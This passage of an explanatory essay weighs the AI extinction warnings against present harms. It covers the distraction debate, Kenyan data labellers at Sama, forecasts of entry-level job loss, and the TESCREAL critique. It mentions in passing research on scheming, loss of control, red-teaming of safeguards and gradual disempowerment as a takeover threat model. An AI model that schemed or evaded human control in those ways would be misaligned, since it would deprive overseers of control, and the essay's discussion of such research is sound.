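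Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, counted more than 350 signatories to the extinction statement. This time they included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, alongside Hinton and Bengio. Leaders of Meta did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Several signatories came from well outside the industry, including the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister. The press release also called it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing, but the statement itself did not mention that damage.

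The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy on the day it was published. The charge fits the statement better than it fits the pause letter. The letter would have halted OpenAI's next model, and nobody from the company was among its early signatories. OpenAI's chief executive did sign the statement, which required nothing of him. But an executive who sincerely feared extinction could have signed it just as easily, so these signatures are weak evidence either way. The charge also doesn't explain why McKibben signed, since he had no AI product to sell.

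### What the warnings might divert

In June 2023 the journal Nature published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, notes that the subject had recently reached the White House and 10 Downing Street. That October, Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, said more specifically that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

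The distraction claim is that talk about catastrophe causes present harms to receive less public concern, press coverage, research effort, money or legislation than they otherwise would. Each of these needs its own test, since voters might worry about biased software as much as ever while their representatives spend a year on superintelligence.

Blake Richards and colleagues argued in the magazine Noema in 2023 that the distraction occurs because people and institutions have limited attention. Their attention is limited, but focusing on one danger of AI could draw it away from a subject unrelated to AI, or lead people to consider AI's other dangers. The claim is harder to test because of timing. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT brought both new investment in AI and new worry about extinction, so the worry may not have caused a change seen since 2022.

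The distraction claim can be useful to companies too. In November 2023 Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out "proximate challenges".

Critics usually assert the diversion without measuring it. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, lists three "direct, observable consequences" of treating speculative risks like demonstrated ones: misdirected policy and funding, dominant firms that escape regulation by posing as the only credible guardians of safety, and a public that accepts present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse. He does not measure any of them.

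### Public concern

The best test of the distraction claim looks at public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, presenting AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ only in subject.

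Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. If warnings of extinction distract people, those who read them should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, some of which would look significant by chance, so the table uses their corrected significance levels.

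| Rating of present harms | Scale | First measured | Repeated in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February), significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. But only one of the six figures for present harms points towards distraction, a fall of 0.42 in their perceived impact in February. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance (a corrected P value of 0.051, against the usual threshold of 0.05) and did not recur in the larger June study. In every group of the June study, people also thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

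The article's title is stronger than this evidence supports. Hoes was more careful when she told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went further than the title and concluded that the distraction claim "simply is not true". LessWrong is a forum whose users have long worried about catastrophe.

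The experiments can't support that conclusion. Participants read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the critics worry about years of coverage. Ratings also don't force a choice, since a person can give both kinds of risk ten out of ten. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rank risks in the first two studies, but their published test of distraction uses the ratings. Above all, their subjects were members of the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

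Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention for long. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages on 1,063 people, argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such talk has not produced lasting public pressure for regulation, and that people grow more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, people campaigning to prevent catastrophe have their own reasons to talk about present harms.

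### Research effort

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety research, which they defined as work on misalignment, misuse, loss of control and similar dangers in highly capable systems, grew from 34 papers in 2020 (0.5 per cent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Ethics research, on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, grew from 318 papers to 1,213. Its share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent, but safety research outnumbered it in 2025.

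Ethics research nearly quadrupled during the boom in safety research, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that safety research held it back. But at the machine-learning and language conferences, the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 per cent. Safety research may have displaced some ethics papers there, or other AI research may have grown faster. It is impossible to tell from the totals what today's safety researchers would otherwise have studied.

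Silva and Oduro were mainly interested in race. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention it in the title or abstract, and none mentions Black communities. Only 77 of the 4,226 ethics papers, or 1.8 per cent, mention them. At that rate, about 40 of the safety papers would do so, so the absence is unlikely to be chance. Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that Western thought treats one kind of person, the prosperous white man, as if he were all of humanity. In their view, AI safety researchers do the same when they decide which harms count as catastrophes.

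Their sorting rules account for part of the gap. They acknowledge that they classed most work on social bias in language models as ethics, so a paper on racial bias would seldom count as safety. They therefore also examined the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, and found only three that described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. The models read only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed any discussion of race in the body of a paper. The labels were fairly reliable. A second model disagreed with the first on 131 labels, and one of the researchers reviewed these and upheld the original in 96 cases.

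They also found that only 28 of the safety papers were mainly about control, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which counts against the distraction claim. Nearly three-quarters dealt with interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended. Much of this work is useful for products already on sale. If safety papers have crowded out ethics papers at these conferences, very few of those safety papers were about catastrophe itself. Work on catastrophe may be more common in company reports and preprints, which the study left out.

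*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) maps co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same field. Of the possible pairs of a safety researcher and an ethics researcher, 16.9 per cent were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent if the field labels were assigned at random.

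These figures show a divide, but the 83 per cent overstates it, because just over half of the same authors had published work that matched keywords from both fields. The figures also aren't evidence of distraction, because two groups of researchers can ignore each other without either taking anything away from the other.

### Press coverage, money and law

The evidence on press coverage is thin. Hoes and Gilardi cite a study of British headlines to support the view that alarmist coverage often takes up existential themes. To show that these themes displaced other coverage, someone would have to count stories about discrimination, surveillance and data work before and after the spring of 2023, and no good count seems to exist. The pause letter did bring the critics some coverage. Reuters and PC Gamer reported their objections because the letter had cited their work.

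The funding data are little better. The Ford Foundation, a major funder of work on present harms, gave Gebru's institute a three-year grant of $1 million in 2021 and a two-year grant of $1.1 million in August 2023, after the letter and the statement appeared. It gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. So funding did not collapse at once, but these figures end in 2023, and nobody knows what the foundations would have given without the warnings.

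The American and British governments responded differently. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as dangerous models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025. The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days after Biden signed the order, had a narrower agenda, with three of its four round tables on risk devoted to catastrophic dangers. The organisers said that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to problems such as bias and misinformation. The summit's focus would count as a distraction only if those processes achieved less as a result.

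AI firms' own safety frameworks provide better evidence for the critics. Each framework lists the model abilities that require the firm to act. Silva and Oduro note that these mainly concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most frameworks have no similar trigger for discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover it. A firm whose framework doesn't cover discrimination can follow all its own safety rules and still release a model that discriminates. But the critics would also need to show that firms would have written rules on discrimination if nobody had worried about catastrophe.

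### Whether to work together

Some of the ill feeling between the two sides comes from remarks prominent people made in 2023. Rolling Stone asked Hinton about the risks Gebru had described. According to Silva and Oduro, he answered that machines replacing humans as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Democracy Now! that once everyone is extinct, all these other issues "cease to even matter".

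Tegmark's remark is true, but how to divide effort between the problems depends on how likely extinction is and whether anything people do now would make it less likely. To someone who thinks the chance of extinction is negligible, the remark sounds like a reason to put off dealing with discrimination for ever. Roytburg and Miller call this "deferred justice".

Critics have other reasons for not joining the AI safety movement. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors think that anyone who joins a campaign against "digital minds" helps to advertise them, and some critics also object to the movement's intellectual roots, which they trace to eugenics. Silva and Oduro worry that safety will absorb research on race, and they warn against reading their results as a case for bringing it in "on safety's existing terms". For example, a safety team could add a score for racial bias to its tests without speaking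 to the people affected. About 1 per cent of safety papers used data from human participants, compared with nearly 10 per cent of ethics papers.

Safety researchers also complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" may be too vague for an engineer to build into a system. Roytburg and Miller call this the scoping argument. The complaint is sometimes fair, but Bender and her co-authors asked for disclosure of training data, which is quite specific.

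Cooperation is most obviously useful where one field's remedy causes the other field's problem. Silva and Oduro found studies showing that filtering toxic text, removing offensive language from models, and training models to align with human values can all harm racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. The studies appeared as ethics research, some at conferences that publish few safety papers, but anyone building a safety filter needs to know about them.

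Roytburg and Miller propose joint tests that a model would pass only if it both resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and treated different groups fairly. They also suggest that researchers use interpretability tools to audit models for bias, and that conferences set up mixed review panels. Less persuasively, they cite "broad support" for the 2023 moratorium as common ground, although some of the best-known ethics researchers had publicly opposed it.

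Experts' worries don't divide neatly into present and future either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who chose the three areas of risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), centralised power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). The second and third are close to harms that Bender and her co-authors had accused the pause letter of ignoring.

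Campaigners have already tried to combine the two causes. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, published a joint letter asking for three American policies to address both current and future harms. In October 2025 the institute assembled a much larger coalition behind its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it would be done "safely and controllably".

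The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reports that the signatories' fears included mass unemployment and the loss of freedom, dignity and human control. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, as a signatory. The Future of Life Institute was pleased that he had signed the same letter as Susan Rice, who served in the Obama and Biden administrations. According to the Center for AI Safety, five Nobel laureates signed too. By 2026 the number of signatories had passed 134,000.

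Signatories disagreed about what they had asked for. One, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal demand for a global ban and praised the coalition for bridging political divides. Russell, quoted in The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction*, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

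Bannon and Rice could sign together because neither had to accept the other's politics. A critic of AI hype who signed would have to accept that somebody might build superintelligence, since a ban makes sense only if that is possible. Some other measures the safety campaigners want do not require that belief. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for watermarks on synthetic media and liability for the harm that AI causes. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors supported watermarks and wanted something close to the liability proposal.

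## Data workers in Kenya and forecasts of mass job loss

The exploitation of workers was the only harm on Bender and Gebru's list that the 2023 pause letter left out. TIME magazine had revealed the best-known case two months earlier. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) described how people in Nairobi read and labelled passages about rape, torture and child abuse so that ChatGPT would not produce such text.

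OpenAI needed the labels because GPT-3, the model before ChatGPT, was prone to abusive remarks, and there was far too much training text for people to clean by hand. It borrowed a method from social media firms, in which people label thousands of passages with categories such as hate speech or sexual abuse, and a program learns from these examples to recognise similar text. OpenAI built such a detector into ChatGPT to catch abusive output, and said the labels also helped it remove abusive text from training data.

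From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco contractor with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India that advertised itself as an "ethical AI" company. About three dozen people labeled the passages, in three teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Three of the workers told Perrigo that they had to label between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, some more than 1,000 words long. Sama said the number was 70.

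The two sides also disagreed about pay. According to workers, the most junior labellers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of $170 a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit. That came to between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour after tax, and more senior staff could take home up to $2. Sama gave a range of $1.46 to $3.74 but would not say which jobs paid the higher amounts. Kenya had no universal minimum wage at the time, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour.

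OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the labellers took home. Sama replied that the rate also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. Paying each of three dozen people an extra $240 a month would have cost less than $9,000 a month in total. OpenAI, which was discussing a valuation of $29 billion a year later, could have paid them more and still had its detector.

All four workers whom Perrigo interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions of a scene he had read. They described the counselling as rare and unhelpful, and two said they could attend only group sessions. Sama said individual sessions with licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and counselling, and that it had understood workers could refuse any task without penalty. Four anonymous interviews are a small sample. The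 evidence on pay is stronger than the evidence on counselling because Perrigo also had payslips and hundreds of pages of internal documents.

Sama ended the work eight months early. In February 2022 it also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, and a billing document classed some of the 1,400 images it delivered as child sexual abuse. Sama said it cancelled everything because OpenAI had added illegal categories after the work began. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it never opened the images. Managers told workers the reason was that TIME had just exposed the conditions of Sama's Facebook moderators. Most of the labellers moved to tasks without the $70 bonus, and others lost their jobs. One labeller recalled managers saying they wanted to protect staff from such material, and replying that the work was how they provided for their families.

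### Lawsuits, unions and the end of Sama

Sama's Facebook moderators, who removed violent and illegal posts, have brought the main lawsuits. In 2022 Daniel Motaung, a South African, sued Sama and Facebook's parent company, Meta, alleging that Sama had dismissed him for trying to form a union. About 185 others sued in 2023, after losing their jobs. Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court* (2026) lists their allegations, which include human trafficking, unfair dismissal and the intentional infliction of mental harm. They want $1.6 billion. According to the Associated Press' *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026), Sama has said in its defense that it offered four times the local minimum wage and unlimited mental health support.

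Meta argued that it could not be sued in Kenya because it had no operations there and did not employ the moderators directly. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in September 2024. It also overturned an order that would have kept the moderators on salary until the case ended, as TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* points out. After further delays, the labour court ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination. This was a procedural step, though allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* presents it as a ruling in the workers' favour. The case was still before the court on 19 October 2026.

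In February 2026 Swedish journalists reported that Sama's staff were reviewing recordings from Meta's smart glasses. According to the AI Incident Database, the workers had seen nudity, sex and bank cards, and some of the people in the recordings did not know they were being filmed. Meta ended its contract, and Sama announced that 1,108 people would lose their jobs. A Sama worker says in PressAfrik's *IA au Kenya* that some staff blamed colleagues who had talked to the press. In November Sama told its creditors in a letter that it was winding down, Perrigo (2026) reported in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*. A judgment against Sama may now be worth little, so it matters more whether the court holds Meta responsible.

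Publicity has so far hurt Sama's workers. The OpenAI contracts, the Facebook moderation and the smart-glasses work all ended after bad press, and people lost work each time, which neither the critics nor the workers had asked for. Mathenge's *Data Workers Organizing* traces the African Content Moderators Union, formed in 2023, to the complaints of data workers at Sama. A newer body, the Data Labelers Association, wants better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Koebler (2026) reports in *'AI Is African Intelligence'* that the association held one of its largest events in Nairobi in February 2026.

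### What hidden labour says about the machine

Adrienne Williams, Milagros Miceli and Timnit Gebru generalized from such cases in *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an essay in Noema. They argued that millions of badly paid people keep supposedly intelligent systems running, and that talk of thinking machines makes those people harder to see. Many readers infer that machines that need so much help must be less capable than advertised.

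Whether that follows depends on what the people do. Michael Geoffrey Asia, secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, used to spend eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data company. Koebler reports that he also worked as the human labour behind AI sex bots, switching between characters as an algorithm directed and exchanging messages with people he suspected were in the United States. A customer who thought software was writing those messages mistook Asia's ability for the software's.

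Labelling is different because the system can keep running after the labellers stop work. Sama delivered its last batch to OpenAI in March 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Nobody in Nairobi had to read each answer before it reached the user. The labels also contributed little to ChatGPT's fluency, which came mainly from its training text. Building a system may take a lot of this kind of labour, but that doesn't make the finished system weak.

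It can make the system unreliable in particular ways, though. One Sama worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label an erotic story that began with a rape and later became ambiguous about consent. The document Perrigo saw recorded no reply. If labellers have to guess at such cases, the detector is trained on their guesses. New products and new kinds of abuse also need new labels, so firms that advertise autonomous systems keep hiring people to correct them.

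The critics therefore have a stronger case about whom AI harms than about what it can do. Their evidence also makes it harder to separate safety from present harms, because the labelling was safety work in the ordinary sense. OpenAI defended it as a necessary step in making its products safer.

### Half of all entry-level jobs

Some AI firms have said far more about the human work their products will replace than about the human work that goes into making them. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. He said governments and other AI companies were sugar-coating what was coming. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*.

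Critics of AI hype see this forecast as a sales pitch to employers. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and a manager who hears that competitors may soon do without half their junior staff has a reason to buy. The charge is more plausible here than it was for the extinction statement, because few customers want a product that might kill them, while many employers would like to spend less on wages.

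There is some evidence against the claim that forecasts of mass job loss are a sales pitch. Amodei also suggested taxing AI companies' revenue to support people who lose their work, and acknowledged that this was not in his own interest. Jensen Huang also profits from AI, since his company Nvidia supplies most of the industry's chips, but he said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. Huang may think that frightening the public is bad for sales. Neither man's interests are evidence of how many jobs will be lost.

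### The job that AI cannot do

Many critics reject forecasts of mass job loss but still think workers are at risk. Bender and Hanna argue that AI won't take most people's jobs but will make those jobs worse. Cory Doctorow, a novelist and technology campaigner, says that AI can't do your job, but that a salesman can still persuade your boss to replace you with it.

Their example is the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023, in which about 11,500 members of the Writers Guild of America stopped work for 148 days. The writers feared that even a chatbot that wrote badly could lower their pay. Studios pay less for a rewrite than for an original script, so a studio could have a chatbot produce a poor first draft and pay a writer the rewrite rate to make it usable, though the writer would in effect be doing the whole job. The union's new contract prevents this. Studios may not count AI output as source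 material or require writers to use AI, and they must tell writers when material they are given is AI-generated. The contract left open whether studios can train models on the writers' scripts.

The two halves of the critics' position seem to conflict, because an employer who replaces staff with something that can't do their work should soon regret it. Some employers do regret it. In May 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was about to close a helpline whose staff had recently voted to unionise, and had a chatbot called Tessa to offer callers instead. It took Tessa offline that month after users said the chatbot had given them dieting advice. One way to reconcile the two halves is to say that employers make mistakes, but then many of the lost jobs should come back.

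Employers may also know that the result is worse and accept it, because customers or patients bear the consequences. In that case the jobs may not come back. This is probably the strongest version of the critics' argument, and it's why they discuss who controls a workplace as well as what the software can do.

A third possibility is that AI does part of a job well. If software takes over two-fifths of the work of five junior analysts, three analysts can do the rest, and two jobs are lost even though the software can't do any of the five jobs in full. Doctorow's line is still true, but only because "your job" means the whole job. Anyone who defends the line this way has conceded that the software can do a good deal, and is closer to Amodei than to a critic who thinks it useless.

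### What the payrolls show

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to follow the same firms month by month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at any time. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen divided occupations into five groups by how far a language model could help with or take over their tasks, using ratings that OpenAI's Tyna Eloundou and others had produced with GPT-4. They then measured how employment had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

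| Workers in the sample | Change, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs | about +4% |
| Aged 35 to 40, all jobs | about +11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, all jobs | about −2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | about −11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | about +10% |

The study's headline figure comes from the last two rows. If the number of young people in exposed jobs had grown as fast as the number in other jobs, it would have reached 110 per cent of its old level. Instead it fell to 89 per cent, which is 19 per cent below that figure. A year earlier the shortfall was 15 per cent. Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment shows no sign of mass displacement, which agrees with the Danish and American studies that found no effect on overall employment.

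The gap opened mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Employment fell in occupations where people use AI to do a task in place of a worker, but held steady or rose where they use it to help with the task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at codified knowledge, the sort that textbooks and courses teach, and that beginners have little else to offer. Their measure of how people use AI comes from Anthropic, which classified conversations with its own model. Anthropic's connection to the forecast at issue makes that source relevant, but it doesn't explain why only young workers fell behind.

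Other causes are possible. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates as soon as the paper's first version appeared in August 2025. American rates rose steeply from the spring of 2022, and costlier borrowing discourages hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked, and that it remains when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to rates or exclude technology firms.

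Remote work is a harder alternative explanation to dismiss, because people can do most of the jobs a language model can help with from home. A firm whose staff work from home might hire fewer beginners because they are hard to train remotely, and its payroll would then look much as it would if AI had taken the beginners' work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for whether people can do an occupation remotely and how much of it they actually do that way, and the gap persisted. They add that remote work would not obviously produce a gap that follows the use of AI to automate tasks. This weakens the remote-work explanation but does not rule it out, because remote work and exposure to AI so often occur in the same jobs that their effects are hard to separate.

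*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the study, acknowledges other weaknesses. The gap shrinks after accounting for education, some of it began before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. The role of education is hard to interpret, because education could be a rival cause of the gap or the way AI produces it. The headline figure in earlier versions of the study was adjusted for conditions at each firm. Such estimates still point the same way but have become more sensitive to the choice of method, so the study now presents the simple comparison first. Other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. However, they date the start to 2022, and ChatGPT was not released until November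 30 of that year.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. If it did, Amodei was right about who would suffer first. The scale he forecast has not come about so far. His range runs from May 2026 to May 2030. At the early end, employment of young workers in exposed jobs was down by about a tenth, not by half, and the economy as a whole had lost no jobs.

The data don't clearly support the critics either. Hiring would fall if AI could do a beginner's tasks, but it would also fall if managers had only heard that it could and were waiting to see. In the second case, forecasts like Amodei's would be part of the cause. The gap has widened steadily, which is some evidence that employers aren't making a temporary mistake, since they have had more than three years to notice if the work wasn't getting done. Base pay has hardly changed, which is evidence against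 the idea that employers are using AI to pay existing staff less. But the sample includes only full-time employees, so it leaves out the freelance writers, illustrators and data workers for whom the critics expect the worst.

### Bargaining power

Some people who worry about catastrophe have come to see job loss as a route to it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies have served ordinary people partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI does these things better and more cheaply, institutions can neglect people without suffering for it. Competition pushes each institution to rely on AI even if nobody wants the overall result, and people who have lost their economic value have little power to force a change. Unlike Carlsmith's argument, this one does not depend on AI seeking power. Amodei's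 January 2026 essay contains a short version, in which democracy depends on the economy being unable to run without the population.

The argument is weakest in assuming that political influence depends so heavily on being useful. Pensioners do no paid work but have a lot of influence in most democracies because they vote. Norway draws a large income from oil and has remained a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that democratic protections developed in societies that needed their workers, and that nobody knows how long they would last in a society that didn't.

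The critics see the same loss of leverage as an ongoing conflict between employers and employees. Workers can lose leverage without AI. When Sama stopped moderating Facebook, the work went to another contractor, Majorel, and the moderators allege that Majorel refused to consider them. The critics favour the usual remedies for such a conflict, namely unions, contracts and courts.

Those remedies would also help with the longer-term danger, but the strongest of them, collective bargaining, works only while employers need the workers. The writers won their contract because the studios could not make scripted films and television without them for long. If software had been able to write the scripts, the 148-day strike would have cost the studios much less. Workers who think the critics may be underestimating what AI can do therefore have the most reason to bargain now.

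## The TESCREAL paper and the critique of an ideology

Gebru's institute, DAIR, studies the badly paid labour behind AI systems and the beliefs of the people trying to build AGI, according to Time. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres published their main work on those beliefs, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, in the online journal First Monday in 2024. They ask why so many organisations treat AGI as an obvious goal when those organisations can't agree on what it is, and argue that the goal comes from twentieth-century eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children.

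They also argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything. This argument has nothing to do with eugenics, though people often treat the two as one argument. The history is about the people who want AGI, while the testing argument is about what they want to build, so either could be right if the other were wrong.

The acronym is older than the paper. At a public event in July 2023, transcribed as Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres said that they and Gebru had found it unmanageable to list every movement each time they named somebody. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), has ties to all seven. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen for a while called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter. The letters stand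 for:

- Transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to exceed the limits of the human body and mind.
- Extropianism, a libertarian branch of transhumanism that looked forward to limitless growth in intelligence and lifespan.
- Singularitarianism, the belief that self-improving AI will bring about a break in history, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects in 2045.
- Cosmism, in the version that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published in 2010, the hope that humanity's successors will spread through space and re-engineer the universe.
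- Rationalism, the community around the LessWrong forum, which tries to reason better and pays particular attention to AI.
- Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good, at first mainly against global poverty.
- Longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, or in its strong form the overriding one.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a hostile essay in the magazine Asterisk, Brennan considers cosmism nearly the same as extropianism and points out that, without the C, the letters can be rearranged to spell REALEST.

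### From eugenics to AGI

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for efforts to get people he considered fit to have more children and everyone else to have fewer. California sterilised people it judged unfit from 1909 to 1979, and Nazi Germany used the programme as a model. Torres distinguishes this first wave of eugenics from a second, which began with the genetic engineering of the 1970s and aims to change individuals directly.

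The British biologist Julian Huxley links the two waves. In 1957 he wrote that the human species could "transcend itself", and he called the idea transhumanism. Two years later he became president of the British Eugenics Society. The University of Fribourg notes that he went on promoting eugenics after the Second World War.

The rest of the lineage runs through people who knew or funded one another. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a summary of the paper, traces it chronologically. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988. On the Extropian mailing list in 1996, leading figures ranked races by intelligence, while members worried that the press would call the movement neo-Nazi. In 1998 Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. In 2007 Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI, aiming at what he called "transhuman AGI". Shane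 Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with early money from Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding, including $500 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's companies.

Gebru had expected a subtle connection and was surprised to find what she called "a direct link to eugenics". The personal connections are well documented, but it is less clear what ideas people shared through them. People like Goertzel wanted both to improve human beings, as Huxley did, and to build an intelligent machine, as DeepMind did, but many AI researchers have wanted only to build the machine.

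Torres says that transhumanism is "uncontroversially" a form of eugenics, known as liberal eugenics because it leaves the choice to individuals. But the sterilisation programmes were wrong in large part because they were coercive. Torres answers that a liberal programme would end up restricting freedom too. That may be true, but it is a prediction about human enhancement and has little to do with chatbots.

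There is better evidence that some of the old attitudes to intelligence have lasted. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, described an internal metric that subtracted points from a candidate with an average IQ of 100 and gave points only for IQs above 120. People who score one another this way deserve some scrutiny when they offer to act for humanity.

### Paradise and extinction

Gebru describes the hope of an AGI utopia and the fear of an AGI apocalypse as two sides of the same coin. Torres argues that accelerationists and doomers imagine the same good future, in which people become digital, live indefinitely and settle space, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everyone first.

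Longtermism makes the stakes enormous. Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could hold 10⁵⁸ digital people. By that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save 10¹⁸ lives on average, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. Torres contrasts the estimate with the 1.3 billion people now living in multidimensional poverty, who count for very little in such a calculation.

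The philosophers Gebru and Torres criticise have sometimes put the point just as starkly. Bostrom called even the worst disasters of the past "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In 2019 Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill wrote that people evaluating an action could often "simply ignore" its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years. MacAskill has also defined longtermism more mildly, as the view that influencing the long-term future for the better is "a key moral priority of our time", which leaves room for other priorities.

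Gebru calls the TESCREAL bundle a secular religion that suits billionaires, because they can follow it by trying to save humanity, without giving up their wealth or treating their workers better. She gives the example of Musk, whose company faced a large racial discrimination case in California. She says someone who believes he is protecting trillions of future people can regard that as a small concern.

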